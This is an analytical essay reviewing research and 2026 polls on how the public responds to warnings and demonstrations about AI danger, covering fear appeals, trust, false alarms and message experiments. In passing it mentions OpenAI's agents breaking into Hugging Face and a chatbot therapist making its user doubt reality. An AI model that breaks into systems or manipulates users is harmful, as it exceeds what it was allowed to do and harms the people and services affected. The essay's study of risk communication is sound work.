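*Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) used stories about a shop assistant who flatters a customer. People thought the assistant less sincere when the flattery came before the purchase, when it could affect the sale, than when it came after. People who imagined themselves as the customer, and so had the shopping to think about, were less suspicious than people who watched, unless something made the motive obvious. An AI company makes its sales motive obvious when it publishes a warning in the week of a product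 launch.

A frightening message can still persuade people who know its purpose, though knowing may weaken its effect. In a 1983 experiment, Fukada warned some women beforehand that such a message was meant to persuade them. The message's effect on intentions averaged about 0.72 across the four groups that got this warning and 0.93 across the four that did not. The effect on the warned women was still large, and the difference between the averages is small enough that it could be due to chance.

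The speaker also matters less to people who are listening closely. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) told some students that they would later have to discuss the topic of a message. Six arguments persuaded those students more than two did, and whether they liked the speaker made no difference. Students who did not expect to discuss the topic were swayed by how likable the speaker was. A legislator who has to question witnesses about AI next week may therefore pay more attention to the details of a demonstration than someone who sees ten seconds of it on the news.

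Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources at first, but became less sceptical as they stopped connecting the content with its source. People's immediate reactions to a warning from an AI company they distrust may therefore understate its later effect. A false claim from a distrusted speaker could gain acceptance in the same way.

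### Losing trust faster than gaining it

A company or research group that plans more than one demonstration also has to protect its credibility. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power station near their home and rate how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as the discovery of a cover-up, reduced trust far more than good news increased it. Slovic suggested that this happens because bad events, such as an accident on a particular day, are more visible and definite than many uneventful days of safe operation.

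One favourable event did have a large effect. Local citizens and environmentalists got a board that monitored the plant and had legal authority to shut it down. Most of the other good news left people relying on the managers' own conduct. The board let people outside the company act on what they found, which independent verification usually doesn't.

Later studies found the same asymmetry but questioned the explanation. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but people with firm views for or against the technology mostly interpreted events in line with those views. Since more people opposed it than supported it, this alone would make bad news look more powerful. But bad news also had more effect than good news on people with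 no strong view, so some of the asymmetry seems to be real.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative Than Positive?*, found that people had more confidence in research that reported a health risk than in research that reported none. People may therefore at first trust a demonstrator more for reporting a danger. If someone then discovers that the demonstrator staged the result, the bad news is about the demonstrator rather than the technology, and Slovic's finding suggests that several honest demonstrations might not restore trust. The evidence for this is indirect, because Slovic's students rated imaginary events and nobody followed their trust in a real institution over time.

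### False alarms

People can also stop listening to honest speakers who warn of dangers that do not materialise. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt on a freezing night brought a much larger penalty. Each participant saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt, and the experimenters varied how often the advice was a false alarm.

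People trusted and followed advice about freezing weather less when it had produced more false alarms, and they made worse decisions as a result. The effect was modest, and the researchers found no evidence that slightly reducing false alarms would help. Telling people the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. This may be because a mild night after a forecast of a 30% chance of ice does not make the forecaster look wrong.

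Outside the laboratory the evidence is mixed:

- Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths.
- Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But the actual rate did not predict what residents thought the rate was, so it is unclear how false alarms had this effect.
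- Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, interviewed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 had threatened the state and landed elsewhere. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people decided to leave for the second.

These studies compare different places or rely on people's memories of past decisions, so other differences may account for some of the results. Together they suggest that one false alarm does little harm to a trusted forecaster and that a long run of them does some harm. The US weapons operators who stopped noticing warnings from a faulty product are an extreme case, because those warnings were constant and usually wrong.

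Weather forecasters have an advantage over people who warn about AI because the public can see the next morning whether roads froze. Few outsiders learn whether an AI company's warning was right, so someone who distrusts the company may count each uneventful year as a false alarm, even if the company was right every time.

### Evidence that strengthens the opposite belief

In political psychology, the "backfire effect" refers narrowly to people believing something more strongly after seeing evidence against it. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) made the idea famous with *When Corrections Fail*. They gave people a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions included a correction citing the official report that had found none. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed the weapons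 than those who did not.

The backfire effect proved very hard to replicate. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 political issues, chosen because people were likely to resist correction on them. No correction produced the effect. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), which Nyhan and Reifler wrote with Porter and Wood, corrections of Donald Trump's claims made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but did not change how much they liked him.

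That last result resembles an AI optimist accepting everything a demonstration shows and remaining an optimist. Clear evidence probably leaves sceptics unmoved more often than it makes them more sceptical.

Frightening material can create mistaken beliefs. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) tested messages promoting the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine on 1,759 American parents. Pictures of children with the diseases increased belief that vaccines cause autism, and a mother's story about her infant's near-fatal measles increased belief in serious side effects. The frightening material may have increased these beliefs by bringing other fears about children's health to mind. None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. This is a single experiment, but it shows why researchers should ask viewers about related beliefs,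 as well as whether they believe the message.

A demonstration can backfire in a wider sense, by leaving matters worse than silence would have, even when every viewer fully understands and believes it. Wood and Porter's result is not evidence against this.

### Threats that people cannot avert alone

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection concerned health, and people could usually follow the advice on their own. People can also protect themselves against some AI dangers. For example, a family that has heard a cloned voice can agree on a password that evening, and advice to do so is ordinary efficacy information. But almost nobody can personally prevent a stranger from using a chatbot to attack the power grid.

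The results for such shared dangers are weaker. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Messages about dental hygiene had an effect of only 0.10, even though people can look after their teeth by themselves, so the low figure for shared dangers isn't good evidence that people ignore threats they can't avert alone. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted changes in attitude, put the effect for the environment and society at 0.24, close to their overall average. Each of these single-topic estimates is based on 16 samples or fewer.

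Witte applied her model to dangers that individuals cannot control, such as nuclear accidents and DNA technology. These hazards combine high perceived threat with low perceived efficacy, so she expected people to manage their fear instead of the danger. People living beside a reactor might deny the risk, ignore the reactor or join angry protests. Protest seems out of place in that list, because one resident can't make a reactor safer but a large enough protest might get it inspected or closed. For a collective danger, political action may be the most effective response available to an ordinary person, and a researcher who counted it as fear management would mistake a successful warning for a failed one.

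People facing such a danger also want to know what others can do to protect them. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll near two French nuclear sites in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened. Presenters of an AI demonstration might similarly explain that a particular safeguard stops the attack just shown, or that a pending bill would require companies to install it. This information would probably work as sunscreen does in Witte's example, but most fear-appeal experiments tested advice that people could follow themselves.

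Unlike the public, officials can order a test, pay for a defence or change the law. Witte's model should therefore apply fairly well to a minister watching a demonstration, who can act on the danger as a patient can take a treatment. The minister is otherwise unlike the people in the experiments. Nearly half the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection were aged 18 to 22, and a minister may have to find money in a budget or win a vote before acting, unlike a student deciding whether to get vaccinated.

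## Experiments on messages about AI danger

Since 2024, researchers have run a few experiments on messages about AI itself. Most participants were online volunteers who read something for a few minutes and answered questions right afterwards. The messages usually changed the belief they addressed, but had weaker and less consistent effects on views they didn't directly address, such as support for regulation.

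### Headlines and articles about catastrophe

Bender and Hanna's complaint that talk of doom distracts from present harms is partly a claim about psychology, which an experiment can test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five short news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in tone.

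The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was the largest. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

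Hoes announced the result on social media by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but points out that any bias it reveals would have pushed her towards the opposite finding.

Participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Warnings about extinction could therefore still crowd out other subjects in newspapers and parliaments without changing any reader's ratings. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

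In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person changes how people see it, and found that it made little difference. To check that their method could detect a change at all, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on severe risks from AI, and kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

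After reading the packet, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the answers about society were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not, and the answers about safety testing were 37 times as likely. Views on whether users or developers are to blame for harm barely changed, and neither did overall expectations about AI replacing human workers. The results were inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI, a constant topic among writers on catastrophic risk.

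The drop in confidence about safety testing could be a bad sign, because testing is one of the main remedies on offer. The packet may have made the threat look bigger and the remedy look weaker. Under Witte's model, that combination can make a message backfire. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the change in questions may explain some of the drop. They also compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers, not with people who had read something else.

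### A talk at Harvard

A live event lasts longer than a reading task, and the audience can raise objections. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed arguments and counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that the audience filled in before and after the event.

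The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Of the 89 who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer both times, and the average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. That 20-point rise overstates how far the typical person moved, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle cross a boundary.

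People who had known less beforehand moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about whether AI will kill everyone. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the risk, assuming unimpeded development, was 50%. AI researchers had given 5% in 2023 in answer to a similar question without that assumption. Self-selection limits whom the result applies to, although it doesn't explain why people's views changed during the evening. Those who find the idea absurd mostly didn't attend, and the same talk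 might have bored or annoyed them.

There was further selection among the people who attended. About 180 people came and 129 filled in the first survey, but Kestin and Soares had no matching second survey for 40 of those. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 was 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of the rise came from Soares's arguments. Some people may have given a higher answer because they had just spent an hour thinking about the subject, or because they sensed that a higher answer was expected. If a second audience had heard an equally long talk on another AI topic and its average had risen by 4 points, Soares's arguments would account for only about 2 of the 6 points. A third audience, listening to a skilled opponent, might have moved down by just as much, which would suggest that newcomers move toward the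 view of whoever is speaking.

Just ten people described themselves as experts, too few to show that the talk worked only on people who knew too little to argue with it. Two of the ten changed their answers. If experts moved up as often as people who had heard "a great deal", about 8% of groups of ten would still contain nobody who moved up. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people impressed by the talk may have felt that they had known very little. Most of the experts gave the same answer twice, as Byrnes would expect of people who had already heard the arguments.

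People began with similar estimates regardless of how much they knew, but by the end those who had known less tended to give higher ones. Their estimates had moved away from the AI researchers' 5% and towards the speaker's view. Experts disagree about which of those is closer to the truth, so we can't tell from the survey whether the newcomers' concern became more warranted.

### Concrete dangers and personal stories

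Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk less about extinction, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to many capability demonstrations, scored modestly, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

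This kind of ranking shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. A message that comes last may still change minds, as Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophic headlines did. The winning message may not achieve much, since people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the worry with political action. With only three messages per theme, a single sentence can also greatly affect a theme's score. One about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been neutral.

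The ranking also doesn't show whether people were put off by abstraction or by catastrophe, because losing a job is both more concrete and less catastrophic than extinction. A film of a chatbot explaining how to make a nerve agent would be both concrete and catastrophic. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, were looking for messages that mobilise people, and a message can do that without giving anyone an accurate idea of the danger.

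One way to make a remote danger more concrete is to have people imagine it happening to them. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built software that helps people write about a possible event in their own lives, with an AI suggesting how each passage might continue. The event was a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to medical training grants in one experiment (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites in the other (894 people). Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same issue, and others used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

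Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. It clearly changed opinions on policy only in the second experiment, where support for protecting satellites was 0.54 standard deviations higher than among people who read the expert's story and 0.67 higher than among people who wrote about something irrelevant. In the first experiment, the corresponding differences in support for science funding were 0.16 and 0.10, the latter not statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. The second experiment also used different and more detailed policy questions, which may explain part of the gap.

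As at Harvard, people who knew little about the subject tended to change their views more. In the science funding experiment, the effect on policy opinions was close to zero among people who already knew the subject fairly well.

Neither story was about danger from AI, although an attack on satellites is similar to what some demonstrators show. The software could presumably make an attack that will never happen feel as close as a likely one, so a demonstrator who used it would still have to tell people how likely the attack is.

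### Explaining how the danger arises

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested with 500 Americans whether people judge the risks of chatbot health advice better after learning what causes them. The comparison group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. Everyone else read cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a chatbot answering badly, something like a small demonstration. About half of the people who read these cards also got cards explaining the mechanism, for instance that chatbots generate text by probability and that it is hard to trace where their claims come from.

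The cards reduced trust in chatbots, which averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who read them and 3.13 in the comparison group (d = −0.45). Trust fell further when the cards dealt specifically with health risks. Explaining the mechanism seemed to lower trust a little more, but this result was not statistically significant (p = .071). A larger experiment might find a small effect.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, with or without the explanation of the mechanism, although Zhou and colleagues had also predicted that they would. Confidence averaged 3.85 among people who read the cards and 3.97 among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect may have depended on the reader. People who knew more about AI were more confident if they had read the cards, while people who disliked analytical thinking were less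 confident if they had.

So the cards made people warier but did not make them feel better able to tell a sensible use from a foolish one. Feeling less sure can be an improvement for someone who was overconfident, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone's decisions got better. In a demonstration of misuse, the mechanism may be the trick that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. If the result carries over to such demonstrations, explaining the trick would do little for an ordinary audience and might help an attacker a lot.

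*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a two-week study of warnings shown to people while they used a chatbot. The warnings made people less inclined to think that individual answers were correct, but hardly changed their overall trust in chatbots. Of the 45 participants who described their views afterwards, 13 said their stance had not changed. The researchers did not measure whether the chatbot's answers had become less accurate, so it is unclear how much of the extra doubt was justified. People who watch a demonstration might likewise become wary of the particular capability they saw without changing their view of AI in general.

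### Who gives the warning

Few experiments about AI have varied the speaker, and the best of them did not include a company.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) gave 2,142 Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits or harms, credited to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group got no text. People rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when credited to a scientist and by 30 when credited to a journalist. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

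The content had a much larger effect, but mainly on the belief it addressed. The negative text lowered ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points overall and ratings of its effect on humanity by about 11. It raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points, on a scale of the same length. That support was already fairly high without the text, at 42.

Readers had little reason to suspect either messenger of a commercial motive, and the journalist was only passing on what scientists had found. The experiment therefore suggests that people don't care much which of two apparently disinterested sources they hear from. It doesn't show how they would respond to a company that warns about its own model.

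Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, found weak evidence that warnings about AI can promote it. They showed made-up social media posts hostile to AI to 102 people recruited at Chinese universities. People rated AI's usefulness at 4.77 out of 7 after posts by apparent experts and 4.58 after posts by non-experts. More emotional posts also led to higher ratings than calmer ones. But the study had no comparison group that saw neutral posts or no posts, so the experts' posts may have hurt AI's image slightly less than the non-experts' posts did, without improving it. The evidence is also weak because the difference was only 0.19 points and the sample was small and mostly students.

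One experiment did include AI companies as a source. In *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026), 635 Chinese adults each looked at a social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds in April 2026. Each was randomly assigned a post from an AI company, scientists, a government, traditional media, a science influencer or an AI. Zhang measured their fear, how credible they found the post, and their trust in AI before and after seeing it. The published dataset has no write-up of the findings, and with about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. The posts also described a risk without demonstrating it.

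### The missing trial

Researchers have tested a real demonstration of sorts, a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed released in 2018 to teach viewers how convincing such fakes could be. The video ended by revealing the actor Jordan Peele as the voice. In *New article: Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Chadwick explains that he and Cristian Vaccari made three cuts of it and embedded them in a survey of British adults. The cuts without the reveal left many people unsure whether the video was real, though they did not fool people outright, and that uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. A demonstration that circulates without its explanation can therefore do some of the harm it was supposed to warn about. The experiment was about deception and did not test whether the full video gave people a realistic idea of the danger.

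No published trial appears to have shown people an AI system helping someone do serious harm and measured whether their concern came to match the danger. No trial appears to have randomly varied whether a company, an academic or a government presented such a demonstration, either. This is the main gap in the experimental evidence. The presenter could matter a good deal, since the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the sources Americans trust for guidance on AI safety include university researchers, international bodies and nonprofit researchers.

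The missing trial would randomly assign people to watch a demonstration of a system with large measured uplift, a similar-looking demonstration of a system with almost none, or an unrelated film. Each demonstration would be credited to a company, a university or a government agency. Researchers would ask viewers how dangerous they think the technology is, what policies they support and how much they trust the presenter, first immediately and then some months later. If both demonstrations raised concern equally, viewers would be reacting to how the demonstration looked rather than to how dangerous the system was.

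## Surveys: what the public makes of AI companies' warnings

When pollsters asked Americans about AI companies' warnings in September 2026, most took the danger seriously and distrusted the executives describing it. Few seem to have considered AI one of their top issues as voters.

### The September polls

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Only 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful or important, a view common among the industry's critics.

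People also rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate, and 22% very small or nonexistent. In total, 63% rated the risk moderate or higher, but the title goes further than the poll, since someone can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it.

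Shortly before the poll, an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives" and saying that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a long essay calling on the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. The New York Times covered the essay on 12 September, the day before Public First began its survey.

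The resignation was good evidence of sincerity, because the researcher gave up a job and vouched for his colleagues' beliefs while attacking their conduct. Amodei's proposal is harder to interpret, because a joint slowdown would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. Anyone who had followed the news had fresh reasons to think the warnings were sincere, so the 26% might have been higher in a quieter month. It's impossible to know without an earlier poll that asked the same question.

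The two reported answers also make it hard for respondents to say that a company both believes its warning and profits from it. Those who thought so presumably picked whichever motive seemed stronger.

### Distrusting the speaker and believing the warning

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and only 3% trusted them a lot. Given the 73% and 74% figures, at least 47% of Americans must have been both concerned about survival and distrustful of the people warning about it.

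These results conflict less than they seem to, because the polls asked about different things. Politico asked whether AI leaders mean what they say, while Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, which also covers whether the leaders will act responsibly. If a driver tells his passengers that the road is icy and keeps accelerating, they may well believe him about the ice and trust him less as a driver. The Anthropic researcher accused his former employer of much the same thing.

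People may also have become worried about AI independently of the companies. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that more than 40% of liberals, and a similar share of conservatives, were already worried about this in 2023. In August 2026, before the resignation and the essay, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that Americans had grown more worried about AI over the years. Some of this worry may come from films, independent scientists or people's own experience with chatbots.

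People also don't seem to think that a self-interested company has only selfish aims. In May, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies were encouraging the use of AI for each of four purposes. Some 78% said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and 71% said they wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have said yes to both.

Low trust extends beyond the companies that develop AI. Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before.

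Distrust of AI companies may have more effect on which remedies people want than on whether they believe in the danger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. They also preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. A company that announces a danger and offers to deal with it alone will therefore probably persuade more people that the danger is real than that the company should handle it alone.

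Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm; 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Many people probably fear both, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Capability demonstrations usually show misuse, the danger that more Americans already put first. That may make people more willing to listen to a demonstrator, but more of the viewers will also have expected the result.

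### Belief without priority

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). 25% of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2 of the 27 percentage points, so roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 points out of 73). Both estimates are rough because of rounding, but voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone seem to have been barely more likely than others to treat it as a top issue.

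Saying that voters "don't care" is too harsh, because someone limited to choosing two issues could care a great deal about AI and still pick prices and healthcare. The question as reported also gives no time frame, so some voters may have been thinking of the distant future.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will stay theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it, and then opinion moved fast. Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI matter to voters. If they are right, a demonstration may change what people believe without changing how they vote, because it doesn't affect their own lives.

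Other polls also found that people worry more about AI's effect on the country than on themselves. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), an earlier release with the same title, reported that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those with a job were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete. By contrast, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of them gave electricity costs as a reason. A data centre can raise a household's bills next year, so it is easier to treat as a political issue than extinction is.

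Resignation could also produce the gap. A voter who believes no politician can prevent extinction has little reason to make it a priority, and may avoid the subject, as Witte's model predicts. The Argument's figures don't separate resigned voters from those who think the danger is remote. A demonstrator would need to know which kind of voter was watching, because resigned voters need to hear what can be done about the danger, while the others need evidence that it is close.

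The September warnings did not make AI voters' top priority. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). AI may still be rising from a low position. In a spring survey reported by Gizmodo, it ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more in importance than any other.

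### Party differences

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The people who were "almost certain" were split evenly between the two groups. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a much wider gap, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious.

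The political gap is fairly new. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a similar divergence. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, although overall confidence had barely changed.

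AI companies addressed their warnings to everyone, so the warnings alone don't explain why only liberals became more concerned. President Trump has dismissed fears about existential risk and made AI development a priority, which may have reassured some of his supporters and alarmed some of his opponents. If attitudes to AI become part of people's political identity, demonstrations may persuade fewer people, just as Britons with firm views on genetically modified food mostly interpreted news about it to fit those views.

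The parties are closer on policy. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. More Republicans than Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%). The gap was wider on pausing development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured in the Politico poll.

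### How much depends on the question

About a quarter to about three quarters of Americans fear for humanity's survival, depending on the poll. In March, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, and 41% were concerned.

| Poll in 2026 | What people responded to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
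| YouGov, March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The dates and samples differ, but the wording probably accounts for much of the range. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can consistently say both that they are concerned AI "could potentially" threaten survival and that extinction is unlikely. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because some people will take it to mean that the event is probable and others that it would be terrible.

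None of these questions called for a probability, so the answers can't establish whether public concern is warranted. One person may call a 3% risk "moderate" while another uses the word only for a 40% risk. Kestin and Soares avoided this problem at Harvard by offering percentage ranges, and a national pollster could do the same.

Poll results also depend on the answers offered. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

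The AI Policy Institute showed how large this effect can be by keeping a proposal's wording the same and changing the alternative. Asked to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no rules specific to AI, 57% of voters chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safety rules, only 38% did. Support for federal oversight also varied by 19 points, from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. It therefore seems safe to say that a majority favours oversight, but not to rely on any one percentage.

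Even larger majorities agreed with simple statements, such as the 86% who agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and here the pollsters mentioned no drawback. Quinnipiac's finding of 86% support for independent standards is somewhat stronger evidence, because Quinnipiac warned respondents that the standards might slow development.

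### Why polls can't credit a demonstration

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. Between the last two polls, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 11-point rise came before both events, and the 2-point fall could easily be due to chance, since the March poll alone had a margin of error of 3.3 points.

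Opinion on the pace of AI was similarly stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February. YouGov (2026) reported 71% in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in October, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The apparent rise and fall may reflect differences between the three organisations' methods more than any change in opinion.

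The year's events may still have had an effect. Someone can become much more afraid of an AI-assisted cyberattack without expecting more harm from AI in daily life. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they did between the parties in the Rutgers survey. A question about human survival would be a better test, but Quinnipiac reported none in March, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 73%.

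If concern about survival had risen from 60% in March to 73% in September, the rise could have come from the Mythos announcement, the break-in, the resignation, Amodei's essay, news about jobs, or several of them. The whole country lived through the same six months, so there is no comparison group.

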